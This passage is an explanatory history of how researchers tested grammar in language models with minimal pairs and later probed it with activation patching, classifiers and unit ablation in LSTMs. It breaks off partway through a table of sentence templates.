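# From minimal-pair tests of syntax in language models to the paired prompts of activation patching

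## Language models, minimal pairs and activation patching: the basic terms

A minimal pair is a set of two sentences or prompts that are alike except for one controlled difference. Linguists use such pairs to show where a rule of grammar applies. For example, *The author laughs* is grammatical and *The author laugh* is not, and they differ only in the verb's ending. From 2016 on, researchers gave language models pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence and checked whether the grammatical one got the higher probability. This is called targeted syntactic evaluation. Researchers later used matched prompts for activation patching in transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. They ran a model on two matched prompts, copied numbers from inside the network in one run into the other, and measured how the prediction changed.

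### Probability, logits and surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, start from the phrase "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which *blue* or *clear* is likely and *refrigerator* is not. To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its words, each taken in the context of everything before it:

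P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Modern models work with tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) count four tokens for *Colosseum* in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For most of what follows, readers can think of tokens as words.

A neural language model does not produce probabilities straight away. It first computes a raw score for each word in its vocabulary, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Two candidate words share the same divisor, which cancels when one compares them:

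logit(is) − logit(are) = ln [ P(is) / P(are) ]

This logit difference depends only on the two words, not on how the remaining probability is distributed across the rest of the vocabulary. When the difference is 0, the two words are equally probable. When it is 2, the model gives *is* about 7.4 times the probability of *are*.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) takes the logarithm in base 2, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. Psycholinguists already used surprisal because it correlates with how hard people find a word to process.

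### Why a good average can hide bad grammar

The usual yardstick for a language model is perplexity, the inverse of the probability it gives to a held-out text, adjusted for the length N of that text:

perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity equals 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, and lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a toy language of three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives *red* 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text *red red red red blue*. One can read perplexity as the number of equally likely candidates the model has for each word.

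Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Perplexity fell to 170 with one preceding word as context and to 109 with two. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first word of context, and none of these models could connect a verb with a subject five words back.

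Marvin and Linzen (2018), whose test suite in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* set the pattern for much later work, argue that perplexity is a poor measure of grammar because it combines success at common word combinations, meaning and syntax. Syntax contributes little, they argue, because most sentences are simple and most words can be predicted from nearby words. Even agreement between subject and verb, which seems to depend on syntax, is usually easy to predict. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network to predict whether a verb in Wikipedia would be singular or plural from only the nouns before it, and it was right about 95% of the time.

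An average over all words can hide errors on rare ones. Suppose a verb with a hard-to-find subject turns up once in a thousand words, and one model gives the correct form a probability of 0.4 while another gives it 0.05. The second model does 3 bits worse than the first on that verb, but spread over a thousand words, those 3 bits raise a perplexity of 100 only to about 100.2, a difference too small to notice. Marvin and Linzen cite a real comparison by Tran and colleagues in 2018, in which a network built on attention had a slightly better perplexity than a recurrent one but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

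### LSTMs and transformers

A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the basic update as *h*ₜ = g(U*h*ₜ₋₁ + W*x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ represents the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, U and W hold learned weights, and g is a fixed non-linear function. Another matrix turns the new state into logits for the next word. The formula sets no limit on how far back information can come from, but that information must be preserved through every update in between. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates to help preserve it. Hockenmaier, in lecture slides on natural language processing, describes a gate as a list of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list element by element, controlling how much gets through. An LSTM also has a second list,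 the cell state. A forget gate scales what the cell state already holds, an input gate scales what the current word adds, and an output gate scales what passes into the hidden state. If one number in the cell state encoded a plural subject, a forget gate close to 1 would preserve it through *to the cabinet* until the verb.

A transformer keeps a separate vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, rather than a single state that travels along the sentence. A stack of layers updates these vectors by addition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component that make these updates. An attention head moves information between words by computing a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, forming a weighted sum of the information there, and adding the result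 to the current position's stream. A feedforward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It contains neurons, each of whose values scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits. Because every update is an addition, the logits can be written as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feedforward block, and one for the original word vector, provided one treats a normalisation step as a fixed rescaling. A researcher can therefore measure how much a single head directly adds to the logit of *are* relative to that of *is*.

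In both architectures, any number or vector that the network computes while it processes an input is an activation.

### The grammar in the pairs

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that an English present-tense verb changes form to match its subject, as in *The author laughs* rather than *The author laugh*. When the sentence has only one noun, choosing the verb form takes little more than remembering the previous word. The choice is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In *The key to the cabinets is on the table*, the subject, *key*, is singular, but the noun next to the verb, *cabinets*, is plural. *Cabinets* is an attractor, which Linzen and colleagues define as an intervening noun of the opposite number from the subject. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would produce *are*. People make such mistakes too, and psycholinguists had studied them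 for decades before anyone tested a neural network on such sentences.

Three other phenomena recur in the test suites. A reflexive pronoun such as *himself* has to match a noun in its own clause. *The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself* is grammatical, but *The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed themselves* is not, even though the plural *bankers* comes earlier in the sentence. Negative polarity items are words such as *ever* and *any* that, to a first approximation, have to be in the scope of a negation. Marvin and Linzen contrast *No students have ever lived here* with the ungrammatical *Most students have ever lived here*. In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as *what* or *who* (the filler) corresponds to an empty position later in the sentence (the gap). Wilcox and colleagues give the example *I know what the lion devoured at sunrise*, where *what* corresponds to the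 missing object of *devoured*. Replacing *what* with *that* makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Each test compares the two sentences in a pair because no probability cut-off can have all grammatical sentences above it and all ungrammatical ones below. As Marvin and Linzen note, there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so some must fall below any cut-off. Comparing two sentences of the same length and nearly the same words avoids this problem.

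How a researcher compares the two sentences depends on where they differ. In an agreement pair they are identical up to the verb, so the researcher can stop at *The author* and see whether *laughs* or *laugh* is more probable. In the polarity and filler-gap examples, the sentences differ early, but the error appears only at a later word. The researcher then has to compare the probabilities of whole sentences, or measure surprisal at a word that both versions share, such as *ever* after *No students have* and after *Most students have*.

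### Activation patching

A test of this kind measures the model's output but does not show how the network produced it. One could train a separate classifier to recover the subject's number from the activations, but its success would show only that the information is present, as Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) point out in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of research on syntax in transformers. The direct way to find out whether the model uses the information is to change an activation and observe the output.

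Ablation, a coarse way to do this, sets the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Its drawback is that activations may carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt *The Colosseum is in*. The network has to represent that the text is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Ablating a component that matters to any of these may worsen the prediction without showing which one was affected.

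Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. We first run the model on a second prompt, *The Louvre is in*, and save the activations. We then run it on *The Colosseum is in*, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one feedforward block at the landmark's name, with the value saved from the Louvre run, and let the computation continue. Finally, we compare the logits of *Paris* and *Rome* with those from an unpatched Colosseum run. If the logit of *Paris* has risen relative to that of *Rome*, the copied activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The language and the kind of fact are the same in both prompts, so neither can account for the shift. To look for where the network represents the language of the text, we could use the same procedure with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source.

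Lincroft and colleagues show such a patch in a browser tool they built for people without technical training. The model completes *The Colosseum is in the city of* with *Rome*. When they copy in a single layer 20 activation from the word *Tower* in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts *Paris* instead. One patch on one pair of prompts is only a demonstration, and researchers normally repeat the procedure over every layer and position and over many pairs.

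A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the component it replaces may still matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simple case in which the output depends on two components together, so replacing either one alone may have no effect. Lincroft and colleagues take the lack of effect to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, which is often but not always right. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that elicits the behaviour under study the clean prompt, and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Copying activations from clean to corrupted shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from corrupted to clean shows which are necessary for it. The two directions may identify different components.

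### Two kinds of pair

Linzen and colleagues use four sentences about a key on a table to introduce agreement. The sentences can be arranged in a grid.

| Beginning of the sentence | *is* | *are* |
|---|---|---|
| *The key* | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| *The keys* | ungrammatical | grammatical |

A grammaticality pair uses one row. The researcher keeps the context fixed, changes the final word, and checks which word the model makes more probable. A prompt pair uses both rows. The researcher changes the context from *The key* to *The keys*, keeps the same two candidate words, and measures how their relative probability changes. Both procedures draw on the same four probabilities, so the algebra connecting them is short.

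A minimal pair that differs only in the verb, such as *The key is* and *The key are*, does not work for activation patching. The text before the verb is identical, so in a model that processes text from left to right, every activation that bears on the choice of verb is identical too. Copying these activations from one run into the other would change nothing. Patching needs two contexts that differ, and both should be ordinary English.

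Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran into this in *CausalGym* when they adapted an existing collection of syntactic tests for experiments on the internals of models. The original agreement items came in sets of four sentences, two grammatical and two ungrammatical. In one set, the grammatical sentences were *The author near the senators is good* and *The authors near the senator are good*. They dropped the ungrammatical sentences, cut the grammatical ones off before the verb, and used the same attractor in both. This left *The author near the senators*, which requires *is*, and *The authors near the senators*, which requires *are*.

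By 2024, researchers could turn a minimal-pair test into an activation-patching experiment almost mechanically. Yet only 19% of the 337 articles on syntax that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, with a cut-off in July 2025, used methods that intervene on the model. The historical question is how research moved from minimal pairs to the paired prompts of activation patching, and whether the first practice led to the second or merely came before it.

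The similarity between minimal pairs and the paired prompts of activation patching is weak evidence that one led to the other. Experiments in general change one thing and hold the rest fixed, and activation patching also draws on causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Citations, reused sentences and researchers who did both kinds of work would be better evidence. Subject-verb agreement is the natural place to look for them, since it suits both kinds of pair. Indirect object identification, the task of completing a text such as *John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to* with the right name, is a harder case because the sensible answer is *Mary*, but *John* would break no rule of agreement.

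## Agreement tests for LSTM language models, 2016 to 2018

The first agreement tests for neural networks drew on psycholinguistic experiments. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played 40 participants the beginnings of sentences, such as *The bridge to the islands*, and asked them to repeat each one quickly and finish the sentence however they liked. The subject and the second noun, called the attractor, could each be singular or plural. The participants made 63 agreement errors, 57 of them after beginnings whose two nouns differed in number. In 50 of those 57, the subject was singular and the attractor plural, as in *The bridge to the islands were crowded*. Adding adjectives to put more distance between the subject and the verb made no reliable difference.

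All of these beginnings were grammatical. *The bridge to the islands* and *The bridges to the islands* differ in one ending and need different verb forms, so they already form a prompt pair. The researchers who first tested neural networks on agreement reused the attractors, and later the four combinations of singular and plural nouns, but they scored a network by comparing two verbs after the same beginning.

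### Sentences from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues, who cite Bock and Miller for the effect of attractors, took their test sentences from Wikipedia rather than writing them. They searched for sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off before the verb, and noted whether the verb was singular or plural. This gave them about 1.35 million items. They used only 9% for training and kept 90% for testing so that the test set would include enough of the less common constructions.

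The main network was an LSTM with 50 hidden units. It read the words up to the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural, with an error rate of 0.83% on the test items. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, it was 17.6%. A version that saw only the nouns got up to 84% of the four-attractor sentences wrong, so the full network was probably using words such as *of* and *that* to work out which noun was the subject.

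This network was trained only on the singular-or-plural question, so it was not a language model. To test whether word prediction alone would teach agreement, Linzen and colleagues trained another LSTM to predict the next word. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb in the original text, for example *write* and *writes*. The model was wrong on 6.78% of the items, eight times as often as the main network, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A language model from Google, then the state of the art, had almost 2,000 times as many parameters but was hardly better. It got 28.5% of the sentences with one attractor wrong, against 32.6% for the small model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words does not provide enough information to learn agreement, and that networks also need some direct training on grammar.

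### Nonsense sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, re-examined that conclusion and also found a gap in the test. A network can get the verb right in *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark* by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods, without identifying which noun is the subject.

They took sentences in four languages from treebanks, collections of text marked with grammatical structure, and kept those with at least three words between the two words that must agree. They then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The idea goes back to Noam Chomsky's *Colorless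 green ideas sleep furiously*, which is grammatical but makes no sense.

The scoring method was the same as in 2016. The language model read the words before the second of the two agreeing words, and was scored as correct if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the form with the opposite number. In the nonsense sentences, neither form was ever the model's most probable next word, but this does not matter because the test only compares the two forms with each other.

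The LSTMs had 650 hidden units per layer and learned from 90 million words of Wikipedia text per language. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram, original | 5-gram, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
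| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs' accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points on the nonsense sentences, where meaning could not help, but stayed far above the 5-gram model's. Italian speakers who had to choose between the same two forms were right 94.5% of the time on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two or three points better than the LSTM. In Italian, both the speakers and the LSTM also became less accurate as the number of attractors rose.

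The English figures are less reliable than they look because they come from only 41 sentences in two constructions, and accuracy changed in opposite directions for the two. When a clause separated the verb from its subject, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense ones, but when the test word was the second of two joined verbs, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low 67.5% to ambiguity in the original sentences. For instance, both *need* and *needs* can follow *if you have any questions or* if they are read as nouns.

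Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English LSTM on the Wikipedia sentences from 2016. It made far fewer errors than Google's model and almost as few as the network trained directly on verb number. This showed that word prediction could teach agreement and that the 2016 failure was specific to the language models tested then. The researchers credited careful tuning, though they could not say which difference in the training had mattered.

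### Writing the sentences by template

The 41 English sentences illustrate a problem with testing on real text. Sentences with difficult grammar are rare, and a collection that people have annotated by hand contains few of them. Automatic parsers can search much larger collections, but they make more mistakes on complicated sentences, which are the ones the test needs. Natural sentences also differ from one another in many ways at once. For these reasons Marvin and Linzen generated their test sentences from templates. Each template is a small grammar. The one for simple agreement has four rules:

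- Simple agreement → D MS MV
- D → *the*
- MS → *author*, *pilot*, …
- MV → *laughs*, *smiles*, …

D stands for a determiner, MS for a main subject and MV for a main verb. The grammars are non-recursive, meaning no symbol can lead back to itself, so each template produces a finite list of sentences that a program can write out in full. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs this way. They used separate templates for people and for things to keep out sentences like *The apple laughs*. Their sentences are therefore plausible, unlike the nonsense sentences that Gulordava and colleagues used.

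The suite covers subject-verb agreement in ten constructions, reflexive pronouns in three and negative polarity items in two. Most of the phenomena come from psycholinguistic work on human error, including Bock and Miller's. For sentences with relative clauses, Marvin and Linzen also cite *Agreement attraction in comprehension* by Wagers, Lau and Phillips, which studied how attractors affect people's understanding of sentences rather than their production.

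Where an agreement sentence has two nouns that can vary, the suite includes all four combinations of number:

- *The farmer near the parent smiles / smile*
- *The farmer near the parents smiles / smile*
- *The farmers near the parent smile / smiles*
- *The farmers near the parents smile / smiles*

Only the two middle lines contain an attractor, but a network can also get the others wrong. It might have learned that two nouns usually mean a plural verb, as in *the farmer and the parent*. Or it might always give the singular form more probability because singular verbs are more common. Testing all four combinations reveals such biases. It also makes the chance level easy to interpret, since a model whose choice of verb does not depend on the subject will be right on exactly half of the pairs.

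### One word or the whole sentence

The tests of 2016 and early 2018 compared two forms of a single word. Marvin and Linzen point out that this method has two requirements. The error must lie in one word, and everything needed to recognise it must come earlier in the sentence. Agreement meets both. *The author laughs* and *The author laugh* are the same up to the verb, so when one compares the probabilities of the whole sentences, the earlier words cancel:

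ln P(*The author laughs*) − ln P(*The author laugh*) = ln P(*laughs* | *The author*) − ln P(*laugh* | *The author*)

If more words follow the verb, each adds a difference of its own, but usually the verb matters most.

This scheme does not work for negative polarity items, because the two sentences differ in their first word (*No students* or *Most students*) and share the word *ever*, where the error appears. Marvin and Linzen therefore used a more general method for the whole suite, comparing the probabilities of complete sentences.

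The drawback is that no word's contribution cancels out in the polarity pairs. The difference in log probability between the two sentences is a sum with one term for every word, and the rule about *ever* affects only one of those terms. Suppose a model gives *Most students* ten times the probability of *No students* at the start of a sentence. If the other words make no difference, the grammatical sentence scores higher only if *ever* is more than ten times as probable after *No students have* as after *Most students have*. A model could therefore have learned a good deal about *ever* and still fail the test. Marvin and Linzen found signs of this in their word-by-word plots. The LSTM gave *ever* a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to make up for the advantage that the ungrammatical sentence had from its other words.

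Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, later gave this problem a formal treatment. In their account, the probability of a sentence *s* depends on the message *m* that a writer wants to convey and on whether the writer puts it into words grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

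If two sentences convey nearly the same message, P(m) affects both equally, and the remaining difference in probability is due to the error. If the messages differ, an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable because its message is more common. Their example is *Cordelia went to the store herself* against *He went to the store herself*. Sentences about an unnamed man are so much more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia that a good model of English might give the ungrammatical one the higher probability. They found a milder case in GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI, which gave *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

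On this account, an agreement pair is well matched because *The author laugh* is most plausibly a slip for *The author laughs*. The polarity pair is not well matched, because a statement about no students and one about most students are different messages. The choice between scoring one word and scoring the whole sentence came up again with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, the larger suites that followed.

### Results for three models and people

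Marvin and Linzen tested three models, all trained on the English Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues had used. The first was a 5-gram model, and the second was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The third, which they call the multi-task model, was an LSTM that also learned to label each word with a supertag, a detailed description of how the word combines with its neighbours. Its training included explicit information about syntax.

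For comparison, they recruited 100 people online, showed them both sentences of each pair, and asked which was more acceptable. They excluded 16 people who made more than one mistake on ten simple agreement pairs, which probably inflated the human score on simple agreement.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. In an object relative clause such as *that the parents love*, the noun before the clause is the object of the verb inside it. In a subject relative clause such as *that love the skater*, that noun is the subject.

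| Construction and example (grammatical / ungrammatical) | LSTM | Multi-task | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | | | |
| Simple: *The author laughs / laugh* | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| In a reported clause: *The bankers knew the officer smiles / smile* | 99 | 93 | 79 | 93 |
| Two joined verbs, short: *The senator smiles and laughs / laugh* | 90 | 90 | 51 | 94 |
| Two joined verbs, long: *The manager writes in a journal every day and likes / like …* | 61 | 81 | 50 | 82 |
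| Across a prepositional phrase: *The farmer near the parents smiles / smile* | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause: *The officers that love the skater smile / smiles* | 56 | 74 | 50 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause: *The farmer that the parents love swims / swim* | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The same without *that* | 52 | 52 | 50 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause: *The farmer that the parents love / loves swims* | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |
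| The same without *that* | 71 | 81 | 50 | 79 |
| **Reflexive pronouns** | | | | |
| Simple: *The senators embarrassed themselves / herself* | 83 | 86 | 50 | 96 |
| In a reported clause: *The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself / themselves* | 86 | 83 | 50 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause: *The manager that the architects like doubted himself / themselves* | 55 | 56 | 50 | 87 |
| **Negative polarity items** | | | | |
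| Simple: *No / Most students have ever lived here* | 40 | 48 | 6 | 98 |
| Across a relative clause: *No authors that the security guards like / The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous* | 41 | 73 | 60 | 81 |

When the subject was right before the verb, the LSTM did about as well as people. When a phrase or clause came between them, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, while people's stayed between 82% and 88%. Training on supertags helped in most of these cases, but accuracy stayed below people's. The LSTM beat people by six points on two kinds of agreement, in a reported clause and inside an object relative clause with *that*. In both, the subject is next to its verb and the distracting noun is at the start of the sentence.

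An accuracy of 56% is close to what guessing would give. The four-way design lets us break down the LSTM's scores by combination of singular and plural, as shown below. The scores for object relative clauses are for sentences about people, with the word *that* included.

| Subject | Noun in the clause | Correct across a subject relative clause | Correct across an object relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
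| singular | singular | 89% | 83% |
| singular | plural | 5% | 51% |
| plural | singular | 30% | 18% |
| plural | plural | 100% | 50% |

When a subject relative clause separated the subject from its verb, the LSTM nearly always chose the right verb form if the subject and the noun inside the clause had the same number, and mostly chose the wrong one if they differed. It was largely matching the verb to the nearest noun. The two nouns differ in number in half of the pairs, so its overall accuracy was close to 50%.

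The scores for object relative clauses are easier to interpret when converted into how often the LSTM favoured the singular verb. With a singular noun in the clause, it did so in 83% of the pairs when the subject was singular and in 82% when the subject was plural. With a plural noun in the clause, the figures were 51% and 50%. Whether the subject was singular or plural therefore made a difference of only one percentage point. These figures fit Marvin and Linzen's explanation that the errors come from attraction and a general preference for singular verbs.

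This calculation holds the two verbs fixed and changes the subject, as researchers later did with prompt pairs. The data for it existed in 2018, but only as counts of right and wrong answers, which omit shifts in probability that don't change which verb is more likely. The subject may therefore have had more influence than one point suggests, and Marvin and Linzen do report that, in their word-by-word plots for object relative clauses, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical word more probability than the ungrammatical one.

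### Doubts about the test

Marvin and Linzen acknowledge weaknesses in their suite, shown most clearly by the 5-gram model's score of 6% on simple polarity items. A model that had not learned the rule for *ever* should have been right about half the time. They suspect that the model relied on the frequency of the opening words, since *most students* is presumably more common than *no students*. The same model scored 60% on the longer polarity sentences, where the grammatical version happened to contain more frequent word pairs, such as *that the* and *the chef* rather than *that no* and *no chef*. Scores on these items, including the LSTMs' scores, therefore partly reflect the frequency of words that have nothing to do with the rule. Marvin and Linzen conclude that it is not always clear what the minimal contrast for a rule of grammar should be.

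On simple sentences with reflexive pronouns, the multi-task model scored 86% overall, but it was right every time with *himself* and *themselves* and only 49% of the time with *herself*. *Herself* is rarer in the training text, so the model may not have learned well that it is singular. Marvin and Linzen also suggest that gender bias might make *herself* less probable after a word like *surgeon*.

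Accuracy also varied by verb. In simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with *is* and *are* but only 60% of the time with *swims*. If it had learned agreement as a fully abstract rule, the choice of verb should not have made such a difference. Other researchers had proposed correcting for word frequency, but this did not significantly improve the overall results.

Marvin and Linzen had hoped to separate grammatical ability from general skill at word prediction, but the models ranked in the same order on perplexity as in overall performance on the suite. The 5-gram model had the worst perplexity (157.5), the LSTM a better one (78.65) and the multi-task model the best (61.10).

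### A better-trained LSTM

Some of the low scores were due to how the LSTM had been trained. To get a baseline for a new training method, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*. Their LSTM had the same number of hidden units and used the same Wikipedia text, but they searched more carefully for good training settings. Perplexity dropped from 78.65 to 53.73, and average accuracy over the 15 constructions rose from 68% to 85%, compared with 88% for people. Accuracy rose from 57% to 89% on agreement across a prepositional phrase, and from 40% to 96% on simple polarity items. The new LSTM matched or beat people on 7 of the 15 constructions, all of which tested agreement.

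The amount of training text also mattered. When Kuncoro and colleagues trained an LSTM on about a fifth of the sentences, its accuracy across an object relative clause was 54%, compared with 77% for the LSTM trained on all of them. The first LSTM was also smaller, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap.

They trained each network ten times from different random starting points. The ten full-size LSTMs had almost identical perplexities, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points on agreement across an object relative clause and 12 on polarity items across a relative clause. Results from a single training run, such as the 2018 LSTM results, can therefore be far from the average for that type of network.

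This was the second time that better training had overturned a negative result. In 2016 language models seemed unable to learn difficult agreement from word prediction, and in 2018 LSTMs seemed to do far worse than people. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence about what an architecture can learn, though a high score is better evidence, at least for agreement, where the pairs are well matched.

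### From scores to units

Two systems can have similar error rates for different reasons. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, gave people and LSTMs the same sentence beginnings, taken from a 1992 experiment by Bock and Cutting. Some contained a prepositional phrase (*The demo tape from the popular rock singers*) and others a relative clause (*The demo tape that promoted the rock singers*). Both people and networks made more errors when there was an attractor, and more with a singular subject and a plural attractor than the other way round. But when the attractor was in a relative clause rather than a prepositional phrase, people made slightly fewer errors and the networks made many more.

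Linzen and Leonard trained LSTMs directly on verb number, as in 2016, and the networks seemed to rely on relative clauses being short. To test this, the researchers lengthened *The lion that the tigers* to *The lion that the extremely hungry tigers*. The next verb has to agree with *tigers*, the word right before it, but the networks matched it to *lion* more often as the clause got longer.

Researchers can use well-chosen sentences to infer a network's rule of thumb from its answers alone, but those answers don't show which units store the subject's number or how that number reaches the verb. Gulordava and colleagues ended their paper by naming these questions as future work.

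Linzen and colleagues had already taken a first look inside their number-prediction network in 2016. They gave it 80 sentence beginnings they had written themselves, on the pattern of *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*. The two differ in one word, which determines whether the next verb must agree with *toys* (after *of*) or *boy* (after *that*). This part of the study therefore compared different beginnings, rather than two verbs after the same beginning.

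They then plotted the activation of all 50 units word by word. One unit tracked the number of *toys* through the phrase *of the boy*, but at *that* it reset and began to track the number of *boy*. Another tracked the number of the main subject throughout, and a third tracked that of the most recent noun. In a longer sentence, the activation of the unit that reset at *that* gradually stopped reflecting that the words were inside a relative clause.

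These plots show which units vary with the number of a noun, but not whether the network's answer depends on them. Researchers soon tested this with ablation experiments on LSTMs, switching units off to see whether the network then got the verb wrong.

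## Locating number agreement inside LSTMs, 2018 to 2020

An agreement test measures the share of sentences in which a network prefers the correct verb form. Researchers can run the test, change something inside the network, and run it again. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups did this with the same English LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units each. Gulordava and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia, though not specifically for agreement, and released it publicly.

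### Reading the subject's number and rewriting it

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, first asked where the LSTM stores the subject's number. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and saved the activations after every word. They trained small classifiers to predict from those activations whether the verb was singular or plural. For each layer, they trained five classifiers, one each for the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates.

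The classifiers worked best on the second layer. From its cell state they recovered the right number 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM chose the correct verb, but only 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. To see when the information was lost, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each word position, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the number was already harder to recover at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the cell state now reflected the attractor's number.

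This told them where to intervene. The procedure had four steps:

1. The LSTM reads the sentence up to the subject and stops.
2. Four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state of each layer, predict the number of the verb.
3. The researchers compare each prediction with the correct number and compute the gradient of the error, the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase the error fastest.
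4. They move the activations a short way in the opposite direction and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence.

If *h* is the activation vector and E the classifier's error, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − 0.5 × ∂E/∂*h*

Giulianelli and colleagues chose the step size of 0.5 by trial and error. For a linear classifier with weights *w* that gives the plural a probability *p*, and with the usual cross-entropy error, the formula becomes *h*′ = *h* + 0.5 × (*y* − *p*) × *w*, where *y* is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The update moves *h* along *w*, the direction the classifier uses to distinguish singular from plural, and the step is longer when the prediction is worse.

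One of their examples is *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*. Without the intervention, the LSTM gave *suggest* a slightly higher log probability than *suggests* (−5.70 against −5.75). With it, *suggests* had the higher log probability (−5.69 against −6.44), while the log probabilities of the words in between changed by less than 0.03. On the English test set of Gulordava and colleagues, the intervention raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense ones.

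These gains are smaller than the percentages suggest. The set has 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense versions, so the LSTM got three more originals and 18 more nonsense sentences right. It still got 90 nonsense sentences wrong, down from 108. The intervention also relies on the correct answer, so it could not improve a language model in ordinary use. It is useful as evidence that the classifier detects a pattern the LSTM uses in its own computation. If the LSTM did not use that pattern, a small shift along *w* should not have changed the verb about six words later. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research that intervenes on neural networks, places the experiment among the "first hints" of the current wave of such work.

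### Removing one unit at a time

A classifier reads a whole vector of 650 activations and does not say which of them the network needs. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for individual units with ablation. They wrote seven templates for sentences like *the boy greets the guy*, which differ only in what stands between the subject and the verb:

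| Name | Between *boy* and *greets* |
|---|---|
| Simple | nothing |
| Adv | *probably* |
| 2Adv | *most probably* |
| CoAdv | *openly and deliberately* |
| NamePP | *near Pat* |
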